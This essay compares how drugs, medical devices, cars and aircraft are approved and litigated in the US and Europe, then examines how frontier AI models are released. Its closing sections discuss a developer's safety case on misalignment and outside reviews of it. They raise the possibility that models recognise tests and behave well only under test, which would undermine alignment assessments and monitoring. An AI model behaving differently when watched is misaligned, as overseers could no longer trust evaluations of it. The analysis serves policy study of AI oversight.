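A generic drug maker has no such freedom, because its label must match the brand-name one. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court barred suits claiming that generic makers should have given stronger warnings. *Mutual v. Bartlett* (2013) extended this to claims about a generic drug's design. A generic painkiller had caused much of Karen Bartlett's skin to burn away and left her nearly blind. A jury awarded her $21 million, but the Court overturned the award because the maker could not lawfully have changed either the drug or its label. The Court also rejected the argument that the maker could have obeyed both federal and state law by no longer selling the drug.

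Generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, so most patients can't bring a suit that someone taking the brand-name version of the same drug could bring. The FDA proposed in 2013 to let generic makers update their own warnings, which would probably have exposed them to suits again, but withdrew the proposal in 2018.

Vaccines have a third arrangement. In 1986, after lawsuits had driven several makers out of the market, Congress set up a fund that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. The fund is paid for by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it prevents. In return, the law largely protects makers from lawsuits.

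None of this would help a drug maker whose inspection classifier let cracked vials through. A cracked vial does not match the approved product, so a verdict against the maker would not conflict with anything the FDA had required. In most states the maker is strictly liable for this kind of manufacturing defect, even if the classifier had caught all 299 test vials. The validation report would mainly help the maker defend against a negligence claim or a demand for punitive damages.

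### Cars: federal standards as a minimum

The 1966 law that created federal car safety standards also preserved the right to sue. Compliance with a standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the state law that judges develop case by case. A carmaker can therefore correctly certify that a car meets the standards and still lose in court.

The exception comes from *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was hurt when her 1987 Honda, which had seat belts but no airbag, hit a tree. The federal standard at the time let makers choose among several kinds of automatic restraint and phase them in, because regulators wanted a mix. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a suit demanding an airbag in every such car would defeat that purpose. The Court has kept the exception narrow. In 2011 it allowed a suit over a Mazda with only a lap belt in one rear seat, although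 the standard permitted that belt, because regulators had no comparable reason for letting makers choose.

Driving software seldom has a federal standard that a verdict could conflict with. The competency tests NHTSA is considering could change this. If the agency deliberately let manufacturers choose between ways of handling a stopped school bus, manufacturers might cite Geier to resist suits over their choice.

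Lawsuits can also give force to voluntary standards. Kierans and colleagues explain that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, and that voluntary standards are evidence of that. A carmaker that ignored ISO 26262 would have to explain why to a jury. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly had none.

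### Aircraft: a time limit for small ones

A type certificate does not generally protect an aircraft maker from lawsuits. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the families gave up their claims to punitive damages.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 gave makers of small aircraft some protection. It bars most suits over an aircraft more than 18 years after delivery if it has fewer than 20 seats and was not in scheduled passenger service. A new part starts its own 18-year period. The limit does not apply to makers that knowingly misled the FAA about a danger or to people hurt on the ground.

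American makers delivered nearly 18,000 such aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed lawsuits. Deliveries roughly tripled by 2000, which fits their explanation. However, the economy also grew strongly in those years, and fuel prices and a glut of used aircraft had contributed to the earlier fall.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, found that accidents became less likely once an aircraft was more than 18 years old and its owners and pilots could no longer sue the maker. They attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care. The study can't show whether makers design new aircraft less carefully, because the aircraft it covered were already built.

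### The Tesla verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

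In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent to blame for a death linked to Autopilot. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The defence law firm WSHB noted in *Benavides v. Tesla* that this was the first American verdict to hold the company liable for such a death. A Californian jury had cleared Tesla in 2023 over another fatal crash.

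In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation.

Business groups made the fullest case for Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The victims' side had argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The groups replied that none of these features was standard in 2019, that such braking can cause crashes when there is no real obstacle, and that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. They also argued that if juries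 punish a maker for adding one safety feature without adding three more, makers will leave out the first.

Missing features are a poor basis for blame if the existing feature makes driving safer. But a system that steers well most of the time can also encourage drivers to stop watching the road. McGee had believed that Autopilot would prevent such a crash, according to Electrek. The tugboat case also shows why industry custom need not settle the matter, although custom may carry more weight under Florida's rules on punitive damages.

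The total of $243 million is about 5.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. By the reasoning in the drug example, that would be the right amount if Tesla paid for only about one in six of the harms it was responsible for. Nobody knows the real proportion, and juries don't set punitive damages that way.

The case was a very slow substitute for approval. The jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and by then Tesla had replaced the software many times. But the case did bring out evidence that no regulator had demanded before the car went on sale. Tesla had denied that some of the data from the crash existed, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve it, and the judge penalised the company for withholding it. Most suits reveal less because they end in settlements. In 2024, for example, Tesla settled a suit over the death of Walter Huang, a Californian driver, on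 confidential terms just before the trial.

### Europe: approval is no defence

European law is about to make it easier to sue over software. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date by one day. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

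The new directive counts software as a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

Someone who can't inspect a neural network would find it hard to prove a defect in it. Courts will therefore have to presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker may rebut any of these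 presumptions.

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't do so if the cause was a software update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The maker of a driver-assistance system would therefore be liable for defects in a retrained version as well as the original. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, but for software it controls, that includes knowledge gained after the sale. Some countries restrict this defence, and Finland excludes it altogether, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith.

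Approval gives a European maker much less protection from lawsuits than Riegel gives an American one. The directive excuses a maker from liability for a defect that results from complying with legal requirements, but a type approval usually permits a design without requiring it. European makers therefore face both approval and lawsuits, as they should under Shavell's model.

The directive will take effect unevenly, because each country has to write it into its own law. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into law. The European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal in 2025, and the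 European Parliament was divided in October 2026 over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Does liability explain the differences?

If lawsuits took the place of approval, the products that regulators review most thoroughly would face the fewest suits. American law looks like this:

| Product | Federal review before sale | Suits by injured people |
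|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Full review of the design | Generally allowed |
| Small aircraft | Full review, to lighter standards | Mostly barred 18 years after delivery |
| Cars | None for most functions | Allowed, unless a verdict would defeat the purpose of a federal standard |
| Devices cleared through 510(k) | Comparison with an older device | Generally allowed |
| Devices with premarket approval | Full review | Mostly barred |
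| Brand-name drugs | Full review | Allowed over warnings the maker could have strengthened |
| Generic drugs | Evidence of equivalence to the brand-name drug | Mostly barred over design and warnings |

Cars and medical devices fit the idea that strict approval substitutes for lawsuits, but airliners and brand-name drugs do not. Even for devices, a lack of lawsuits can't explain the strict review, because the review came first and led to the protection from lawsuits. Congress required premarket approval in 1976, and the Supreme Court barred most suits over approved devices in 2008.

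Shavell's four considerations explain more than a simple trade-off between approval and lawsuits does. Drugs need approval largely because patients often can't tell what harmed them. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the suits over its painkiller Vioxx. That is only about $35,000 to $55,000 for each extra case of heart disease that Graham and colleagues attributed to the drug. A company that expects to pay so little per case has too little reason to look for the risk.

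Lawsuits work better for cars, because most carmakers can afford to pay damages and a crash victim at least knows which car was involved. Finding the fault is harder, but a lawsuit can help. General Motors recalled its ignition switches in 2014 after an engineer working for the parents of Brooke Melton, a driver who had died, discovered that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number.

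Airliners are the hardest case for Shavell's account. Everyone notices a crash, public investigators look for the cause, and the makers are large companies with insurance. Lawsuits should therefore work unusually well, yet airliners face some of the strictest approval requirements. A shortage of lawsuits doesn't justify this strictness, though the size of a single disaster may.

Comparing Europe with the United States also gives mixed evidence on whether approval and lawsuits are substitutes. European car buyers have type approval and generally receive smaller damages in court than Americans do, as one would expect if the two were substitutes. But European patients also received smaller damages, and for years their regulators let devices onto the market with less evidence than the FDA required.

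## Why the four systems grew apart

Danger and lawsuits leave much of the difference between the industries unexplained, and history explains some of the rest. Congress created the four American systems in different decades and for different reasons, and has since mostly added to them rather than replacing them.

### Disasters, and the bills that were waiting

Federal approval of aircraft began before there was a large industry to resist it. In the early 1920s anyone could build an aircraft and sell rides in it. The crashes frightened off passengers, investors and insurers, so manufacturers and operators lobbied for federal rules. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots and check that aircraft were airworthy, and the department issued its first type certificate in March 1927.

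On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where controllers did not keep aircraft apart. All 128 people aboard died. Two years later Congress created an independent agency, the forerunner of the FAA, to run air traffic control and write safety rules. The new agency also took over the approval of aircraft designs, although the collision had nothing to do with design.

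Drug makers in the United States have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug since 1938, under a law passed after a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze, and had tested the mixture for flavour and appearance but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

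The next major drug law followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. An American company applied to sell it in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better safety data until the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961. Congress reacted in 1962 by requiring proof that drugs work, even though thalidomide was an effective sedative and the existing safety rule had kept it off the American market. The requirement came from a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating high prices and useless drugs since 1959. His bill was in trouble until newspapers reported the thalidomide story.

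Cars had no comparable single disaster. By the mid-1960s close to 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, mostly one or two at a time, and most people blamed the drivers. The lawyer Ralph Nader blamed the cars in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. General Motors had private detectives investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. In September 1966 Congress passed the vehicle safety act, which relied on standards and self-certification rather than approval before sale. By then carmaking was one of the country's largest industries and brought out new models every year, so requiring approval would have interrupted production in a way that the 1927 aircraft type certificate did not.

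Between 1971 and 1974 A. H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, to about two million American women. Its string was a bundle of fibres that could draw bacteria upwards, and investigators linked the device to thousands of infections and more than a dozen deaths. Congress passed the device law in 1976, but again the plan predated the scandal. In 1970 a government committee had recommended sorting devices by risk. The law let existing devices stay on sale. It also let other makers sell close equivalents, through what became the 510(k) route, so that the older makers would not have the market to themselves.

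The number of deaths did not determine how strict each law was. About 100 deaths in 1937 led Congress to require premarket review for drugs, but it required no such review for cars in the 1960s, when about that many people died on the roads every day. The scandals mainly affected when Congress acted. The content of the laws depended more on the bills and proposals already in circulation, and on how much established business premarket review would have disrupted.

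### The same cars under two laws

America relies on self-certification for cars, while Europe requires type approval. The product is the same, so danger can't explain the difference. A general European caution doesn't explain it either, because Europe left medical devices to private notified bodies while America sent them to the FDA.

Trade explains more of the difference between Europe and the United States. European countries approved vehicles nationally before they had a common market, so a carmaker could need a separate approval in each one. A 1970 directive started the system under which one country's approval counts in all the others. The United States was already a single market, so it didn't have this problem. Europe also had inspection firms that could do the testing and certification. Germany's TÜV organisations grew out of associations that factory owners formed in the 1860s to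 stop steam boilers exploding. Their successors now test cars as technical services and certify medical devices as notified bodies.

Self-certification can evidently work without American-style lawsuits. American courts award larger damages than European ones, which might seem to make approval less necessary, but Canada has relied on self-certification since 1971 even though its courts limit awards for pain and suffering. South Korea replaced type approval with self-certification in 2003. Both countries build many cars for American buyers, which may have influenced them more than their courts did.

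Comparing the rules for brakes and exhaust within the United States is a better test of the liability explanation. A car needs no approval for its brakes but needs a certificate for its exhaust, and the product, maker, country and courts are the same in both cases. A person with asthma, unlike a crash victim, can't tell which car to blame, so lawsuits do little to restrain pollution, and Shavell's model would predict more regulation of it. Exhaust is also easier to approve, because a laboratory can measure it on a prototype, while nobody has an equally simple measure of how safely a car drives.

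Courts also shaped car regulation. The 1966 act requires NHTSA to state its standards "in objective terms", so that a maker can tell whether its car complies. In 1972 a federal appeals court blocked the agency's rule on airbags and other automatic restraints because the specification for the crash-test dummy was too loose to give makers consistent results. Mashaw and Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that such defeats pushed NHTSA away from writing ambitious rules and towards recalls, which judges upheld more readily. Recalls were also politically easier, since they punished a particular mistake and did not raise the price of every car. The agency grew used to acting after defects appeared.

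*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, says that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. The car industry is weak evidence for this claim. The crash comparison of American and European vehicles had mixed results, and Volkswagen's diesel fraud got past government approval on both continents.

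### Drugs and devices under one agency

The FDA regulates both drugs and devices, for the same doctors and patients, so differences in how it approves them can't come from the agency's general character or from American attitudes to medicine. Contraceptives allow an unusually close comparison. In the early 1970s the FDA regulated copper-releasing intrauterine devices as drugs, because the copper helped prevent pregnancy. Searle had to run clinical trials of its device, the Copper-7, and could not sell it until the FDA approved it in 1974.

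The Dalkon Shield did the same job in the same part of the body but counted as a device, so Robins could sell it without federal review. Robins advertised a pregnancy rate of 1.1 per cent, based on a study of 640 women by one of the device's inventors, who had followed them for less than six months on average. Later studies found much higher rates. Both products posed similar risks to patients, but how much evidence their makers needed depended on the legal category.

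FDA approval did not protect Searle from lawsuits either. The company stopped selling the Copper-7 in America in 1986 because of the cost of defending them, even though the FDA still considered the product safe and effective.

Regulators have practical reasons to treat many devices differently from drugs. Engineers can bend a heart wire millions of times on a test bench, but no bench test can show whether a drug prevents strokes. The results of an implant trial also depend on the surgeons' skill, and giving half the patients a sham operation is often unethical. These reasons justify more bench testing and fewer trials, but they don't justify accepting a device because it resembles an old one that nobody tested properly.

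Congress intended the 1976 law to make the FDA eventually require full approval for the riskiest types of older device, but the agency took decades to do so for some of them. It did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016, years after the implant with 95 predecessors had left the market. The FDA had the legal power and plenty of evidence of danger by then, so inertia and limited staff caused much of the delay.

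### Airliners and home-built aircraft

The FAA is just as inconsistent if one considers only physical danger. A person who builds an aircraft at home, doing most of the work for recreation or education, needs no type certificate. An inspector looks over the finished aircraft and sets limits on its use. The builder must usually fly the first 25 to 40 hours away from crowded areas, and may never carry paying passengers. The aircraft must display the word "experimental".

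The regulator, the country and the physics of flight are the same in this comparison, and the main difference is who bears the risk. An airline passenger can't judge an aircraft's design, while a builder knows what the label means and has chosen to fly anyway. The FAA accepts a worse safety record for home-built aircraft. A 2012 NTSB study found that they made up about 10 per cent of the private fleet in 2011 but had 21 per cent of its fatal accidents. A home-built aircraft was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to have a fatal accident as another private aircraft. Many of these accidents happened while pilots were still getting used to an unfamiliar aircraft, so the missing certificate doesn't explain the whole gap.

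Since 2004 the FAA has allowed a form of self-certification, in which makers of light-sport aircraft declare that their designs meet an industry standard. In 2025 it extended this category to larger and faster models. The FAA therefore runs three systems at once, although it is often described as committed to prior approval.

Lawsuits can't account for the FAA's leniency towards people who build their own aircraft. Few of them could pay the damages for a death, and under Shavell's model that is a reason for more regulation. The consent of the people aboard, together with their small number, fits better, but it can't explain the lenient treatment of cars, which also endanger bystanders. Congress gave each agency its own powers and never required the agencies to follow a common principle.

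### The FDA's reputation

In *Reputation and Power*, the best-known account of how the FDA became so powerful, Carpenter argues that the agency's power has come mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance, and that this reputation has also limited its power. He told the Harvard Gazette that people trust the FDA because they believe "the agency has kept them safe" (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010). After Kelsey became a national hero for refusing to approve thalidomide, few politicians wanted to weaken the agency.

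Reputation can also give an agency influence beyond its legal powers. A drug company will follow informal advice if it expects to need the same reviewers' approval again, and doctors and scientists who respect the agency will defend its demands. Carpenter shows that FDA officials were already considering whether drugs worked before the 1962 law required them to, so on this view the law confirmed a practice the agency had partly created.

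The theory also predicts caution, because an agency that approves a harmful drug gets the blame, while patients who die waiting for a good one are hard to identify. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review in Issues in Science and Technology, says an uneasy regulator's instinct is "to delay or interdict". *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a critical review in Reason, describes the same history as regulators entrenching their own power. The critics and Carpenter disagree less about how the FDA behaves than about whether the public benefits.

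AIDS was a good test of whether the FDA is cautious by nature or to protect its reputation, because the epidemic made the people harmed by slow approvals visible. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. The FDA had already begun to loosen its rules, and in 1992 it created a faster approval route for drugs that treat serious illnesses, which accepts early signs of benefit such as a laboratory measurement. The influence of the protests fits the reputation explanation better, since delay had also become a threat to the agency's reputation.

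Reputation is less helpful for comparing industries. The FDA had an excellent reputation in 1962, but it got no general power to review devices for another 14 years, and it then cleared most of them by comparison with older ones. Its original power to review drugs before sale came from the 1938 law, before it had earned most of that reputation. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer quoted by the AI Now Institute, gives crises a larger role, attributing the agency's permanence to its ability to respond to health disasters and prevent them. That fits drugs, but NHTSA doesn't approve cars before sale, so none of its staff can become famous for refusing one, as Kelsey did for refusing a drug.

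### Stable designs and long service records

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer gives a very different explanation for aviation, one that credits approval less. Every test and calculation rests on assumptions about which conditions matter, and some of those assumptions will be wrong in ways nobody can detect beforehand. Downer's starting puzzle is that it should therefore be impossible to know that a new airliner will almost never fail. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software, but Downer extends it to whole machines.

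Yet airliners almost never fail. Downer argues that this is because manufacturers change designs slowly, airlines fly those designs for tens of millions of hours, and investigators study every serious failure. Each new aircraft closely resembles the last, so the lessons still apply. People credit the approval process with knowledge that came mostly from flying the aircraft in service. A new type of nuclear reactor is supported by a similar volume of calculations but has no comparable service record, so he thinks its safety deserves more doubt.

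The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, shows how a test can mislead. Its makers put a cabin section through more than 15,000 simulated flights without a failure, but in 1954 two Comets broke up after 1,290 and 900 flights. Engineers later realised that they had subjected the test section to unusually high pressure before the simulated flights. This had strengthened the metal around its weak points, so the section lasted longer than the cabins of aircraft in service.

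The main example in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) is an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost much of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. The aircraft was 19 years old and had made nearly 90,000 short flights in salty air. Engineers had assumed that a growing crack would open a small flap and let the pressure escape safely, but many tiny cracks joined up instead. Downer argues that some accidents of this kind are unavoidable, because the engineers had good reasons for their false assumption at the time.

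Boeing had estimated that the 787's new lithium-ion batteries would produce smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two of them overheated within ten days, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events in 100,000 hours would have been about 1 in 20,000. The FAA grounded the aircraft for three months while Boeing redesigned the installation.

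But the 787 is also evidence against the strongest version of Downer's theory. It was a big step from earlier airliners, with a largely composite body and many new electrical systems, yet it carried passengers for more than 13 years before its first fatal crash. Its backups limited the damage from the battery failures, which suggests that analysis and testing before release improve safety. Downer could reply that Boeing had used composites in the tail of the 777 for years, so even this step was partly gradual.

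Early aviation supports him more clearly. There were 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, according to Downer (2017), in *Book Review*. If today's airlines crashed that often, and their flights averaged 1,000 miles, there would be about 110 fatal crashes a day. By 1929, airliners had needed type certificates for two years. Certification without experience behind it did not make flying safe, though the standards of 1929 were also much less extensive than today's.

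Regulation and stable designs are hard to separate, however, because approval makes new designs expensive. Boeing kept amending its 1967 certificate for the 737 partly to avoid that expense. This produced a stable aircraft with one new piece of software, MCAS, that the long service record did not cover. A new risk in an old design can therefore go unnoticed if the maker and the regulator both treat the change as small.

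A long safety record doesn't protect against careless manufacture either. The door plug that blew out of a 737-9 over Portland had the same design as the one on the older 737-900ER, which had flown 11 million hours without trouble from it. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, calls such a simple and preventable error endangering a flight an ominous anomaly. The design and the rules had hardly changed, so the most likely cause is that Boeing's working practices had declined.

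### Markets and product cycles

Approval before sale is less of a burden when a product stays the same for a long time. A one-year review equals a tenth of the life of a drug that sells under patent for ten years, but half the life of a device replaced every two years. Drugs rarely change after approval, and airliners stay in production for decades, while makers constantly revise cars and devices. These differences roughly match how much review each industry's products undergo before sale.

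European type approval is the main evidence that short product cycles don't make approval unworkable. European carmakers revise their models about as often as American ones, yet they have worked under type approval for more than fifty years, because an authority can extend an existing approval to cover a change. Short cycles do make approval more annoying, which gives the industry a reason to oppose it.

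The number of manufacturers explains even less. Boeing and Airbus build almost all large airliners, so regulators can get to know them well, and sometimes get too close, as they did with the 737 MAX. But General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made about nine in ten American cars in 1966, and Congress still chose self-certification.

Passengers' fears probably mattered more than industry concentration. In the 1920s, people avoided flying in general after a crash, so one operator's bad aircraft hurt every operator, and all of them gained from common rules. A car crash rarely persuades anyone to give up driving. This difference is a good explanation of why the aviation industry asked for regulation and carmakers fought it, although carmakers eventually preferred one federal law to fifty different state laws.

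### Doctors, pilots and people who admit mistakes

Drugs, many medical devices and airliners reach the public through trained professionals. A regulator can approve a dangerous drug on the assumption that a doctor will prescribe it properly, or an aircraft that only a licensed pilot can handle. Car drivers get much less training and nobody supervises them. On this account, prior approval is practical when the regulator can write conditions into a label or a flight manual and expect professionals to follow them.

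Doctors and pilots can catch dangers that approval missed. In 1961, two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, linked thalidomide to birth defects. An extra pilot in the cockpit helped save the Lion Air 737 MAX on the flight before it crashed.

But makers can use professionals as an excuse for leaving a danger in place. Boeing counted on pilots to correct an MCAS failure, then left MCAS out of their manual. During thalidomide's American trials, the company gave tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, many of whom didn't properly record which patients received them. Professionals affect what evidence a regulator accepts and where it puts the warnings, but they don't explain how strict it is. Surgeons choose both the hip implants that the FDA reviews lightly and the heart valves that it reviews thoroughly.

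Another popular explanation for aviation's safety is its habit of reporting mistakes. Pilots have an unusual incentive to learn from one another's errors, because they die in the same crashes as their passengers. Confidential reporting also protects them from punishment. Most doctors, by contrast, face no physical danger from their own mistakes and may be sued if they admit one.

In a review of Carl Macrae's study of near misses for the LSE Review of Books, Downer points out that learning from near misses is harder than it sounds. The danger was obvious when a jumbo jet cleared a hotel near Heathrow by a few feet in 1989, but a controller who almost confuses two call signs may notice nothing worth reporting. Someone has to decide which of thousands of small irregularities could have ended in disaster.

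Private flying shows that reporting has limited effect on its own. Private pilots can use the same confidential reporting system as airline pilots, but they have a much worse safety record. An airline has staff who can act on a report, while a private owner may have only a mechanic.

Culture can also change while the rules stay the same, as the pressure on Boeing's delegated reviewers suggests. A healthy reporting culture makes every other part of the system work better, but it can't explain why the systems took different forms, because the type certificate is almost fifty years older than NASA's reporting system.

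### A common rule for AI meets the older systems

If history has such a strong influence, it should be hard to replace each sector's existing rules with one rule for all of them. The European Union tried to write such a rule in its AI Act of 2024, which set common requirements for "high-risk" AI in areas such as training data, accuracy and human oversight, and applied them to products through a list of existing safety laws.

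The current version of that list, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, has two parts. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which include medical devices, lifts and toys. The original text, in the AGORA database of AI laws, applied only a few of the Act's articles to products in Section B, which include cars and trains. The European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes future rules for those sectors, and the existing authorities stay in charge. Aviation gets similar treatment. The list doesn't include drug law, so the rules on good manufacturing practice are still the main ones for a classifier in a drug factory.

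This division follows the form of the older laws, not how dangerous the products are (toys are in Section A and trains are in Section B). The Section A laws set broad requirements, makers usually meet them by following standards, and notified bodies check the riskier products. The AI Act works the same way, so it could fit together with those laws. Under the Section B laws, public authorities approve cars and aircraft against detailed technical rules, and the AI Act would have added a second assessment of a different kind.

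*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, and those for other high-risk uses, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027. It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

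The change for aviation was small. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, it extended the duty to consider the Act's requirements to seven more articles of the aviation law. Under the amending regulation, this must not interfere with aviation's existing system of assessment and enforcement.

The Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to Section B as well, but the Council and the European Parliament refused in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*. In return, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where a sector's own law can replace the AI Act's duties because it protects people equally well.

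Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, blame the machinery change on lobbying by parts of the industry. Writing for Europe's trade unions, they describe a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker, and warn that such systems will lack proper AI rules until 2028. The postponement would have caused most of that wait even if machinery had stayed in Section A, because the duties for all Section A products start on the same day. The machinery law also requires a notified body to assess some self-learning safety components already. Their stronger point is that nobody yet knows how much of the AI Act will still apply to machinery after the transfer.

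Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and mainly a way for the EU to gain time. That criticism is fair for the dates, but the change for machinery is bigger because it moves the AI requirements into a law that engineers and inspectors in that industry already use.

No sector moved closer to the common rule, and the two that Europe reconsidered both gained ways to rely more on their own law. Lobbying can't fully explain which sectors escaped the rule, since device makers had the Commission on their side and still lost. Having a powerful public authority can't either, since machinery escaped with nothing like EASA. The older systems also had a practical advantage, because cars and aircraft had had technical standards and enforcement authorities for decades. The EU postponed the high-risk duties largely because the standards were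 late and many countries had not set up authorities to enforce the duties.

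## How frontier AI models are released today

Cars, aircraft and medical devices had safety laws long before anyone proposed a common rule for AI, but general-purpose AI models had none. As of December 2026, no American or European authority has to accept any evidence before a developer releases such a model. The developer decides whether to release it, much as an American carmaker does, but the carmaker must certify that its cars meet federal safety standards, and the United States has no such standards for frontier models. There are voluntary tests, signed promises and reporting laws, but they leave the decision to the developer. The American government has also used a law written for another purpose to force models off the market.

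### The developer's own framework

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have in place before it uses or sells a model with those capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. As in aviation, the precautions are stricter when the possible harm is worse, but the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. It can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revisions to two, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

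Part of that report is in effect a safety case, in which Anthropic argues through eight claims that the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, is low. The third claim is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports it with experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, a review of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each of these shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

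Getting from there to "very unlikely" requires that the four kinds of evidence not be wrong for the same reason, just as a second pump adds safety only if the two fail independently. Suppose each kind would miss a misaligned model one time in five. If the misses are independent, all four will miss it one time in 625, but if one weakness makes them all miss together, they will still miss it one time in five. Anthropic lists one possible shared weakness among the report's limitations, which is that models may recognise more often than it believes that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only under test would distort the alignment assessment, and earlier models may have behaved the same way.

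A framework also binds a company only as long as the company keeps it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the third version of Anthropic's policy had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. He added that a second framework, which Anthropic wrote for legal compliance, has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some merit, since a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals, but a threshold that the company can waive is a weak safeguard.

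### What outside reviewers could confirm

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's models several times in 2026, with varying access. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. It hoped to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, which requires tasks that the model fails. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR lacked tasks hard enough to set a limit from the tests alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

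*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the August safety case on behalf of METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They may therefore stop agreeing within the next few models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

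Reviewers who have only a company's account of its own tests, as Jurkovic and colleagues did, can find gaps in its argument but can't check the facts behind it. FDA staff, by contrast, often reanalyse a drug maker's patient-level data.

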